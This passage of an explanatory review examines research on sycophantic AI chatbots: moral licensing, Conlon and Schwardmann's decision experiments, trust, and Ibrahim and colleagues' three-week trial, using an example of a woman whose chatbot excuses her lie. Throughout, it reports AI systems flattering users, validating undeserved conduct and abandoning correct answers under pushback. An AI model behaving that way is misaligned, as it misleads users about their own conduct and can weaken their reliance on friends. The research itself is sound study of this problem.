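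A "better than average" rating compares a person with others, so it can rise because she thinks more of herself or because she thinks less of everyone else. An AI that agrees with her about gun control may also imply that people on the other side are foolish. The ratings also mix traits related to moral character, such as empathy, with traits that aren't, such as intelligence, so a rise across the whole set is only weak evidence about how moral people think they are. The effect may also be brief, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear rise in such self-ratings after three weeks of conversations about personal problems, compared with a neutral AI.

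Participants also saw the agreeable AI as unbiased and the challenging AI as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. In the research on naive realism, people likewise saw their own opinions as more objective than other people's. If Ana thinks she sees the dinner as it was, an AI that agrees with her will seem fair and one that objects will seem biased.

### Thinking oneself more moral than average

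Most people think highly of their own morals before any AI praises them. In the first trolley experiments, 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the others. If "the others" means the typical participant, at most half of participants can be more ethical than that, so at least 29% overrated themselves. Some of the 79% were no doubt correct, but the result doesn't show which ones.

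This belief may arise because people know their own good intentions but mostly see only what others do. Ana knows she meant to spare her brother's feelings. If he had skipped her birthday and invented an illness, she would have seen only the lie.

This tendency leaves many people little room to rate themselves higher after an AI praises them. On a seven-point scale where 4 means "as moral as the average person", someone who starts at 6 can gain only one point, while someone who has just hurt a relative and rates herself at 3 can gain four. An average over everyone would then hide the larger effect on people who came to the AI doubting themselves, who are also the most likely to ask whether they did wrong. For people who already rate themselves highly, praise might mainly increase their confidence in a rating that hardly changes.

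Someone who believes she is a good person could dismiss an AI's criticism as biased, as people did with the AI that challenged them in the political experiments. She could also accept that she did one bad thing without changing her view of her character. An AI's criticism could therefore lower perceived rightness without much changing her moral self-image, while its praise could raise both.

### Moral credentials

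If praise does improve people's view of their character, it might make them behave worse through moral licensing, in which doing a good deed makes people feel free to do something questionable afterwards. Cheng and colleagues cite a classic paper on this effect, Monin and Miller (2001), as a reason to worry about AI that affirms people without cause.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, explain that past good behavior could license a later questionable act in two ways. With moral credentials, the good behavior changes what the later act seems to mean. If a manager who has shown that he isn't sexist says that a job suits a man better, both he and others will take it as a comment on the job rather than as sexism. With moral credits, the later act looks just as bad as it would have otherwise, but the person feels that earlier good deeds make up for it.

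Monin and Miller tested whether people who have established their credentials as unprejudiced are then more willing to express views that could seem prejudiced. In their first study, participants judged statements about women that were either blatantly sexist or milder. Those given the blatantly sexist statements had more to reject, and so more chance to show that they weren't sexist. Men in this group were then much more willing than men given the milder statements to say that a tough sales job suited a man better (*d* = 0.87). There was almost no effect among women (*d* = 0.10).

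In the second study, participants hired one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best applicant was a white woman, a black man or a white man, depending on the group. People who could choose the woman or the black man expressed stronger preferences for men or white people in a later hiring decision. This happened even when the analysis included people who hadn't chosen the best applicant.

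These results have not held up well. When a group of laboratories repeated the first study, the effect was much smaller (*d* = 0.14) and about the same for men and women. Xiao and colleagues repeated the second with 932 Americans, after publishing their plans in advance. The chance to hire a black applicant made almost no difference to people's later preference for white officers in a police force (*d* between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on whom the analysis included). The chance to hire a woman made people less inclined to prefer men for a sales job (*d* between −0.38 and −0.50). This last effect is the opposite of licensing, and psychologists call it moral consistency, the tendency of people who have done something good to keep doing good.

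Researchers have also combined the results of the many other experiments on licensing. Before they corrected for unpublished failures, the average effect was between 0.18 and 0.32. One correction method put it at 0.18 and another at −0.05, with a plausible range from −0.26 to 0.16. The typical experiment had about 130 participants. An experiment of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect a true effect of 0.18 only about 18% of the time, so the published successes would tend to exaggerate it.

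The failed replications don't rule out licensing. A reviewer of Xiao and colleagues' plan questioned whether picking the most qualified applicant gives anyone a moral credential, since it may show only that the person can judge qualifications. Attitudes to hiring may also have changed since 2001, and the original participants were Princeton students. But if licensing occurs only in particular settings that nobody can specify in advance, the theory is of little use for predicting what people do after talking to an AI.

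Suppose the AI tells Ana that she is clearly a considerate sister, and a week later she still hasn't rung her brother. The theories predict different things:

| Idea | How she sees not ringing him | Whether praise makes her more likely to ring |
|---|---|---|
| Moral credentials | Less bad than before, since a considerate person must be giving him space | No, less likely |
| Moral credits | As bad as before, but she feels she can afford it | No, less likely |
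| Moral consistency | Out of character | Yes |

Researchers could measure the difference between the first two rows. If moral credentials are at work, she should rate her silence as less wrong. If moral credits are at work, her rating should stay the same but she should be less willing to ring. Responsibility diffusion would produce much the same pattern as credits. Asking her whether the AI shares the responsibility would help to tell those two apart, since someone relying on moral credits has no need to blame anyone else.

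Licensing is probably weaker after praise from an AI than after a good deed. People in the classic experiments earned their credentials by doing something, while Ana would only have been told that she is considerate. In the closest test that Xiao and colleagues review, an experiment by Blanken and colleagues, people wrote about themselves either positively or neutrally. Those who wrote positively didn't give less to charity afterwards, although an earlier experiment had found that positive writers gave less. Licensing also seems to be stronger when somebody is watching, perhaps because people care about having proved themselves to others. Ana's conversation is private, and her brother doesn't know that the chatbot praised her.

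An agreeable AI can get around some of this by redescribing what a person has already done. The reply about the pregnancy called the writer "thoughtful" for trying to manage who heard the news. If Ana's AI calls her excuse an act of kindness, she can count the lie as a good deed, which gives her a credential she didn't have to earn. That she would then behave worse is a guess, because Rathje and colleagues measured what people thought of themselves but not how they treated anyone afterwards, and Cheng and colleagues asked about making amends but not about character. Licensing has replicated poorly, so it is at least as likely that someone who hears she is considerate will try to live up to it.

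## Whether agreeable advice changes what people choose

In the experiments on conflicts, people said how right they had been and what they ought to do, but none of the experiments recorded what they did afterward. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* recorded decisions, most with real money at stake, and its results are more reassuring. On average, a chatbot that favored people's initial views still moved their choices away from those views.

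### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions picked at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the whole set from earlier research, so they couldn't choose decisions likely to produce a particular result. Some had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on preferences, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund. Eight were moral, such as whether to tell a customer how good an investment really is. In 24 of the 30, the choice could affect a real payment.

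In one moral task, a person has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever she sends doubles, but there is a 10% chance that it gets lost. The steps were the same for every task:

1. She says which way she is leaning, here toward "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".
2. She either goes straight to the decision or first chats for about three minutes with a default AI or a more sycophantic one. A ready-made opening message, which she can edit, describes the task and her leaning.
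3. She makes her choice and rates how certain she is that it's the best one for her.

Everyone made three or four decisions in each of these ways. Both AIs ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

The main measure compares people who leaned in opposite directions:

divergence = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

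"Up" usually means toward the larger amount. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI, people leaning toward a substantial amount send $2.00 on average and the others send $1.00. If they send $1.90 and $1.10 after a chat, the gap between the groups has shrunk from $1.00 to $0.80. If they send $2.10 and $0.90, the gap has grown to $1.20, and the AI has pushed each group further in the direction it already leaned. Because the tasks used different units, Conlon and Schwardmann divided each choice by the standard deviation for that task among people who hadn't chatted.

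### Choices moved closer together

In an average conversation, 62% of the arguments the default AI raised supported the person's leaning, but people's choices moved away from their leanings. Without AI, the choices of people leaning up and people leaning down were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the default AI, those leaning up chose 0.11 lower and those leaning down chose 0.10 higher, so the gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth.

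77% of the more sycophantic AI's arguments supported the person's side. This AI removed nearly all of the convergence between the groups, but it didn't push them further apart than they would have been without AI.

The 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high, because three of the tasks had only two options. If nearly everyone who leans toward an option goes on to choose it, any change of mind, even a random one, brings the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with ratings of certainty, the gap shrank by 0.14. That result is still very unlikely to be due to chance, and I think it's the safer estimate.

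Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85% correctly predicted that the default AI would be sycophantic, but 82% thought that a sycophantic AI would push choices apart. Only 10% predicted as much convergence as actually occurred. The survey included an explanation of sycophancy before the prediction questions, which may have encouraged the experts to expect harm from it.

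The evidence is weaker for moral decisions. On the eight moral tasks, the default AI narrowed the gap by 0.07, but the plausible range runs from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07, so this doesn't establish that AI brings moral choices together. The effect also didn't differ significantly from the narrowing of 0.16 on the other tasks.

In six of the eight tasks, a higher answer meant more honesty, generosity or cooperation. With the more sycophantic AI, people who leaned toward the high end moved further up, by 0.14, but people who leaned toward the low end didn't move further down. So there is no sign here that flattery made selfish people more selfish, though deciding a stranger's share of $3 is a mild test of that.

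### Surer, and sometimes more accurate

The AIs also affected confidence and accuracy. The table shows changes compared with no chat, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Default AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence that the "up" side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about one's choice, tasks without a right answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |
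| Certainty about one's choice, tasks with a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Size of error, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

With the default AI, people became more certain and, where there was a right answer, more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann accounted for differences between people and tasks, the gain in accuracy from the more sycophantic AI fell to 0.04 and could be due to chance, but the rise in certainty remained.

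The second row matters most for agreeable advice. A wider gap there means that each group became more confident in the side it started on. The more sycophantic AI barely changed which side people chose compared with having no AI, but it made them more confident in their choice. Research on advice predicts this pattern.

### Do people see through flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an AI's advice to be biased toward their own views and that they correct for this bias. In their model, the AI shifts its honest opinion toward what the user already thinks.

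Suppose one person wants to invest $700 out of $1,000 and another wants to invest $300. The AI's honest opinion is $500, but it slants its advice by $100, so it suggests $600 to the first and $400 to the second. If both know about the slant, they remove it and get back to $500. If they then give that opinion a weight of 0.4, the first invests $620 (0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 500) and the second invests $380. The general formula is:

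change in gap = weight × [2 × (slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Here that is 0.4 × (0 − 400), or −$160. The table shows what happens when people expect the wrong amount of slant:

| Slant | Slant they expect | AI suggests | They read this as | They invest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $100 | $100 | $600 and $400 | $500 and $500 | $620 and $380 | $240 |
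| $100 | $0 | $600 and $400 | $600 and $400 | $660 and $340 | $320 |
| $300 | $100 | $800 and $200 | $700 and $300 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $400 | $100 | $900 and $100 | $800 and $200 | $740 and $260 | $480 |

Discounting should therefore fail in two situations. Inexperienced users, who don't expect the AI to be slanted, converge less (third row). Unusually strong flattery can cancel the convergence (fourth row) or push people apart (last row). Batista and Griffiths modeled a user who, like the inexperienced ones, assumes the AI is impartial, which is partly why their conclusions are more pessimistic.

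The third row also shows that even people who take the AI entirely at face value converge, because a suggestion of $600 is still less extreme than $700. This is a weakness in the argument, since convergence alone is not evidence that anyone saw through the flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann's better evidence is that experience with AI seems to help. With the default AI, the gap shrank by 0.26 among people who use AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who use it less often. But frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may simply have given the advice more weight.

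The formula gives different predictions for these explanations. If frequent users differ from other people only in expecting more slant, the gap should shrink more among frequent users, by the same extra amount with either AI. If they differ only in the weight they give advice, the two groups should hardly differ with the more sycophantic AI, whose overall effect was close to zero. The gap shrank by 0.03 in both groups with that AI, which fits a difference in weight better, although the estimates are imprecise.

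Another comparison supports the discounting explanation. With the more sycophantic AI, choices converged by 0.11 among people who use AI for personal advice and moved apart by 0.07 among people who don't. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People who have asked an AI about their own lives may have learned how readily it agrees with them. Conlon and Schwardmann treat all the evidence on mechanisms as exploratory, and I think discounting is plausible but unproven.

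Beginners may not notice a chatbot's flattery, and if they don't, they have no reason to discount its advice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had novices work on technical problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. They mostly didn't notice the sycophancy and attributed the differences between the chatbots to the task or to their own questions. One thought the more sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked it open-ended questions.

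If how much people discount agreeable advice depends on what they expect, a warning should help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with an AI that treated their conduct as justified. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

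The two stronger warnings made people trust the AI slightly less and see it as slightly less objective (*d* between 0.11 and 0.18). The warnings didn't clearly change how right people thought they were (*d* = 0.08 and 0.09) or how willing they were to make amends. The researchers decided in advance that effects below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the plausible range for perceived rightness reached 0.20, so a modest benefit is possible. An effect of 0.20 would be only a third of the difference between an agreeable and a disapproving AI in real conflicts.

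Perhaps people were already discounting the AI's support and learned nothing new from the banner. The experiment can't test this, because everyone talked to the same sycophantic AI.

The correction the model describes may also be impossible for a verdict like the one Ana received. A user can subtract $100 from a suggested amount. But if an AI tells everyone "you did nothing wrong", Ana can't infer an honest opinion from its reply. The best she could do is ignore it, as the calculation for an AI that always agrees implied.

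### What companies offer and what users want

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether the chatbots in their experiment were unusually restrained, which would make these results less reassuring. They sent the opening messages for all 30 tasks, in a version for each user leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included models on the market in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but about three quarters were less one-sided than the default AI in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version.

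Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend since 2024, which seems to conflict with the news report that sycophancy has grown worse. But the measures differ. Theirs covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions, and they counted a reply as balanced when the AI rater found no arguments on either side, which happened in 27% of cases. A model could also give balanced advice about stock funds and still tell everyone who admits to lying that they did nothing wrong.

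People in this experiment didn't prefer the more sycophantic AI. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be chance. Companies might make their models more sycophantic if users wanted that, but these tiny differences give them no reason to.

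Ibrahim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabeled and in random order, and then pick one to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected if all three were equally popular. People who picked it more often said that they felt understood and found the conversation easy. Those who picked the challenging AI more often gave objective advice as a reason.

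Both results can hold if people like agreement up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice between agreement and no agreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with an even more sycophantic one. People may also want different things when they discuss their own lives than when they estimate a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's result shows only that companies have little to gain by making AI more sycophantic than it is now. Companies still have a reason not to make it less sycophantic.

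### Why the conflict experiments look worse

After talking to an agreeable AI about a conflict, people felt more in the right and less obliged to make amends than people who had talked to a disapproving one. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing one AI with another. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left people's choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart, and they could have reported that sycophancy polarizes people. But compared with the group without AI, the default AI brought people's choices closer together, and the extra sycophancy undid this.

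Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no such group, so an ordinary chatbot could have had little effect on people's judgments there too. Research on political attitudes offers some support for this. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that default AI had no effect on these attitudes, while versions instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. Of the possible explanations, existing data best support the comparison group.

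The two lines of research also studied different kinds of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI supported whichever option the person was leaning toward. An AI that did this would have agreed with Ana that she owed her brother an apology. The AI she consulted instead took her side, even though she was leaning the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann's result therefore provides little evidence about people who come to an AI feeling guilty.

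Another possible reason is that people say things they wouldn't act on. People risk nothing by telling a researcher that they don't need to apologize, but in most of the 30 tasks a bad choice could cost them money. Conlon and Schwardmann could test this in part by comparing their 24 tasks with possible payments to the six hypothetical ones, but they don't report that comparison. Choices diverged in only one task, a hypothetical one about the price of coffee, and the difference was of borderline significance. One such result in 30 tasks could easily be chance.

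The AI also had better information in the decision tasks. The rules of a task were the same for everyone, and the AI could work out things the person hadn't considered. In one conversation about contributing to a shared fund, it calculated that every dollar a person put in would return only 40 cents to her. Choices converged more when the AI stated more facts and, in tasks with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. With Ana, the AI has only her account, so it has far less to add. None of these experiments varied whether the AI had heard from the other party, so they don't test this explanation.

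The effect of personal stakes is even harder to assess. Few people's self-respect depends on a forecast of company earnings, and a leaning formed a minute ago is easy to give up, whereas Ana has known her brother all her life. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may confirm people's views more strongly where their identity is involved. Their moral tasks come closest to testing this, and the weaker convergence in those tasks suggests it, but could be chance. Those tasks also asked people what to do next, not to judge something they had already done.

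### Whether people act on personal advice

People's decisions in their own lives are a better guide to what Ana might do than their choices in games with strangers. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 British adults. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobbies group.

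People didn't seem to be much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that an automatic grader rated as high-stakes, as did 62% of those who described their problem as very severe. Giving the AI personal details about the user raised the rate of following advice slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Following the advice brought no lasting advantage in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

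These rates depend on people's own reports, and some may have remembered following advice because they thought they should have. More importantly, people can follow advice without being influenced by it. If Ana had already decided not to apologize and the AI told her she needn't, she could truthfully report that she followed its advice, even though it didn't change her decision. An agreeable AI should score high on this measure because it tends to recommend what people already plan to do. To detect influence, Luettgau and colleagues would have had to ask people what they intended to do before they got the advice.

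The researchers' evidence on sycophancy is mixed. The AI's overall sycophancy score didn't predict whether people followed its advice. When the researchers later split that score into parts, flattery and validation-seeking were each linked to following the advice more often. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which an AI that repeats their own plans back to them would rarely give. These are all correlations, and people who seek reassurance may differ in other ways from those who don't.

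*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. In the trolley experiments, however, removing the reasons made no difference. Perhaps a bad argument makes people reject advice they would have accepted with no argument. If so, the AI's remark that the lie spared her brother's feelings could make Ana less likely to accept its advice, should she remember how upset he sounded on the phone.

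## What happens over weeks of use

Most experiments on agreeable AI last for a single conversation. Ana could talk to the same AI twice a week for years, and an effect that hardly matters after one chat might grow. If the AI's agreement makes her trust it, she may consult it more often and give its later advice more weight. She may also consult her friends less, who might have told her she was wrong. She would then hear fewer objections, which would make the AI seem even more trustworthy. Something similar may happen with other kinds of AI. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, cites work by Glickman and Sharot (2025) showing that repeated exchanges between people and AI can amplify biases.

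Ana would hear less disagreement if she took more of her disputes to the AI, even if nothing else changed. Suppose she has ten disputes a year, and the AI would side with her in 80% of them and her friends in 60%. If she takes two to the AI and eight to her friends, she will hear an objection in 3.6 of them on average (0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 8). If she takes eight to the AI and two to her friends, the average falls to 2.4 (0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 2).

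How far such a loop can go depends on how strong its links are. Suppose agreement first raises trust by an amount *b*, and each unit of extra trust leads to *g* further units by way of more frequent use and fewer talks with friends. The total is then:

*b* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *b* / (1 − *g*), if *g* is below 1

Multiplying the strengths of the links gives *g*, so one weak link can keep it small. If there are three links and each passes on half of what it receives, *g* is 0.125 and the initial effect grows by only 14%. If each passes on 95%, *g* is 0.86 and the effect ends up seven times as large. The model is crude, but it shows why evidence for one link, such as higher trust, isn't evidence that the effect will grow much over time.

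### Agreement, flattery and trust

Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an agreeable AI more than a disapproving one, but praise complicates this finding. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars for about six minutes with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the participant or kept to a factual tone.

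When the chatbots praised people, one that agreed with them seemed less authentic than one that presented both sides (3.55 versus 4.03 on a seven-point scale), but without praise it seemed more authentic (4.09 versus 3.71). People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that agreement builds trust on its own but undermines it when combined with flattery. Among people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 wrote skeptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a man whose chatbot agreed without praising him thought it did so because "I was making good points".

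This evidence is fairly weak by itself. The pattern was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), and participants hardly noticed the praise, rating the flattering chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the factual ones 4.81. The conclusion about trust also rests on a correlation between two ratings that people gave at the same time. The experiments on imagined conflicts make it more believable, because agreement clearly raised perceived integrity only when the AI's tone was impersonal. If both results are right, Ana would be quicker to distrust an AI that gushes over her than one that calmly calls the lie reasonable.

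Adding more agreement to an ordinary chatbot doesn't seem to earn it more trust. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, a mildly agreeable one, a strongly agreeable one and an "objective" one. They instructed the objective version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, while remaining respectful. They first ran standard tests on all four, then had 200 Americans each discuss three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version. People rated it on five-point scales:

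| Version | Correct answers after pushback | Clears both sides of a conflict | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | | |
| Default | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the default AI more than the objective one, by 0.52 points. But neither agreeable version scored significantly better than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed small differences, though a large benefit from extra flattery is unlikely.

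Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between the second column and the last two an accuracy-approval gap. It doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy tests were separate and participants never saw the agreeable versions abandon correct answers under pressure. Participants may also have rated the objective AI lower because of how it disagreed rather than because it disagreed, since its instructions changed both. Its users lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the default. That is often a reasonable response to a good objection, but probably an unpleasant one.

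Trust may not grow much with repeated use either. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, about 50 people chatted with a friendly AI for five days. Afterward, they trusted AI about as much as they did after keeping a journal (*d* = 0.08), although they saw it as much more empathetic (*d* = 0.74).

### Whether people come back

If people prefer an agreeable AI, they will probably use it more. In the last of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of people preferred the agreeable AI to a neutral or challenging one. Neither the topic nor the order in which they tried the three made a clear difference. People who chose the agreeable AI were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. But each conversation lasted only three turns, so people chose on first impressions.

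Larger collections of human choices show a weaker preference for agreeable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had compared AI replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Some of this preference was justified, because many of the users' claims were correct.

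The results varied most for moral claims that an automatic grader labeled invalid, which are closest to Ana's case. For these claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages. It was 3.4 points in a dataset whose raters only imagined having written the messages, and −2.3 points in one that sampled raters from five countries to capture diverse values. People may mind undeserved agreement less when it concerns themselves, but the datasets also differ in who took part and what they asked, so this comparison can't prove it.

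Some users dislike flattery enough to work against it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing ideas they knew were bad, or by asking the same question from another person's point of view. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation. People who post about chatbots on Reddit probably notice flattery more than most, so these comments can't show how common either attitude is.

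Both attitudes fit the finding in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people, if anything, disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the default. Agreement seems to attract users up to roughly the level that ordinary chatbots already provide. None of these studies measured whether people came back on their own. The closest measure is how long they kept talking, which in Naveed and Fain's experiment was about three and a half exchanges per topic, whichever version people used.

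### Whether trust gives later advice more weight

People don't reliably give more weight to an advisor they like or trust. Participants trusted the AI more in the charity experiment and the supposedly human replies more in the conflict experiments, but the more trusted source didn't clearly have more influence in either case. Scott-Sharoni's research, described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, similarly found that people liked personable AI better but were more likely to obey AI that sounded robotic.

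There is some evidence that people become more willing to take advice from an AI as they get used to it. In the main experiment of *Tailored to you*, from Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their reported willingness to follow its suggestions rose a little each day (*d* = 0.08 per session), as did how close they felt to it (*d* = 0.19 per session). The experiment varied how much the AI knew about people, not how agreeable it was. It also had no comparison group that went without AI, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions every day.

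Giving the AI's opinion extra weight doesn't change Ana's answer when the AI just repeats what she already thinks, but it matters when she doubts herself and the AI reassures her, as it did about the birthday dinner.

### Whether people ask their friends less

Ibrahim and colleagues tested in their first three studies whether an agreeable AI could take over some of the role of friends and family. They first asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want in a personal situation, from either an AI or someone close to them. People placed more importance on getting understanding and care (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) from someone close than from an AI. There was no clear difference for practical advice.

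In the second study, people felt more validated by an agreeable AI than by a neutral one. They also felt more understood and cared for (*d* = 0.54), which is what people say they want from friends. They didn't rate the agreeable AI's practical advice any higher.

In a third study, 592 people described a personal situation, named someone they would normally ask about it, and then discussed it with an agreeable or neutral AI. Those who talked to the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand them (*d* = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel that they had talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects are small, and the study didn't track whether participants went on to talk to that person.

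If Ana normally rings a friend after a family row, she might not do so once she feels she has talked it through with the AI. That would matter more than any change in her trust in the AI, because the friend might have taken her brother's side. In *Tailored to you*, comfort with asking other people for advice fell over the five days in two of the three groups. In the third group, whose AI drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The paper suggests that this AI seemed more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person, but that is a guess.

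### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

The fourth study by Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, all running on GPT-4o, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics the researchers had written about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Undeserved agreement on these topics could do harm, so an agreeable AI had a good chance of having an effect in this trial.

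The table compares the agreeable group with the neutral one:

| Measure | Result with the agreeable AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the AI | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| How much more people felt understood by others than by the AI | 0.13 points compared with 0.56 | 0.25 |
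| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | No clear difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference | 0.06 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | Slightly higher (*p* = 0.08) | 0.11 |

By the end, people with the agreeable AI were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those closest to them. They were also very slightly less satisfied with their social lives (*d* = 0.20). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the agreeable AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

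Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the AI set a new standard for feeling understood. Ana's friends might be as attentive as ever but seem slower to understand her than an AI that always does. The gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by others statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers didn't vary how understood people felt independently of how agreeable the AI was. In the separate experiment with 1,099 people, agreement didn't increase blame after one conversation, which suggests that people hadn't turned against the others in their lives.

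The evidence for the two main effects is decent but not overwhelming. Of the four primary outcomes Ibrahim and colleagues planned, only the preference for AI over people differed clearly between the agreeable and neutral groups. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though they preregistered it. They corrected for comparing several groups on each outcome, but not for testing many outcomes.

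It is also unclear whether the agreeable AI lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives, because the group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys and so gave no weekly ratings for comparison. The neutral AI might instead have raised satisfaction, perhaps by helping people see others' points of view, while the agreeable AI left it unchanged.

The difference between the groups in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, but it didn't widen each week as it should have if the loop were speeding up. People's certainty and mood after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Only their feeling that the AI understood them kept growing, and it grew faster with the agreeable AI. This feeling could drive a slower loop. It appears to matter more than certainty, because it statistically accounted for 59% of the shift toward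 asking the AI, while certainty didn't help explain the shift.

### What the missing effects mean

The self-ratings are evidence against the idea that regular agreement gradually inflates people's opinion of their own character. Rathje and colleagues had found that a conversation about politics with an agreeable AI made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average. If each of the twelve conversations in the trial had added 0.05 standard deviations, and the additions had lasted, the total would have been 0.6 standard deviations. The published result implies a plausible range of roughly −0.05 to 0.17 for that total. Split evenly, the top of the range is about 0.014 per conversation.

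Someone could still feel like an unusually good person for an hour after every chat without the effect adding up. People may also come to rate themselves higher compared with people they know, since the plausible range for that effect runs from about zero to 0.23. If the effect is real, it may matter more for conflicts than how people compare themselves with the average person, because Ana's dispute is with her brother.

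The trial provides much less evidence about how people judge particular acts. None of its primary outcomes measured how far people thought they had been in the right in a conflict, or whether they thought they owed someone an apology. Ana could come away from every conversation convinced that she had behaved well and still rate herself the same as before compared with other people. The self-ratings also didn't measure moral character specifically, so they could miss a change in how honest or kind people think they are.

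It is unclear whether the agreeable AI made people more certain of their views. People who used it were more certain than people who used the challenging AI, but not clearly more certain than people who used the neutral one. The challenging AI may have made people less certain, or the agreeable and neutral AIs may both have made people more certain, since talking a problem through can do that by itself. The group without AI had no conversations to rate, so it provides no baseline for comparison.

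In the second study, people did rate the agreeable AI higher for giving them confidence, whereas people in the trial reported how certain they were. These measures could differ because people may give an AI credit for confidence they already had.

### What the trial kept fixed

The trial prevented some of the feedback that could make the effects grow. Everyone in the AI groups had to complete the same number of conversations, so people who trusted the AI more couldn't use it more. Each conversation also started with no memory of earlier ones. That helps isolate the effect of agreement on people, but many real chatbots remember their users.

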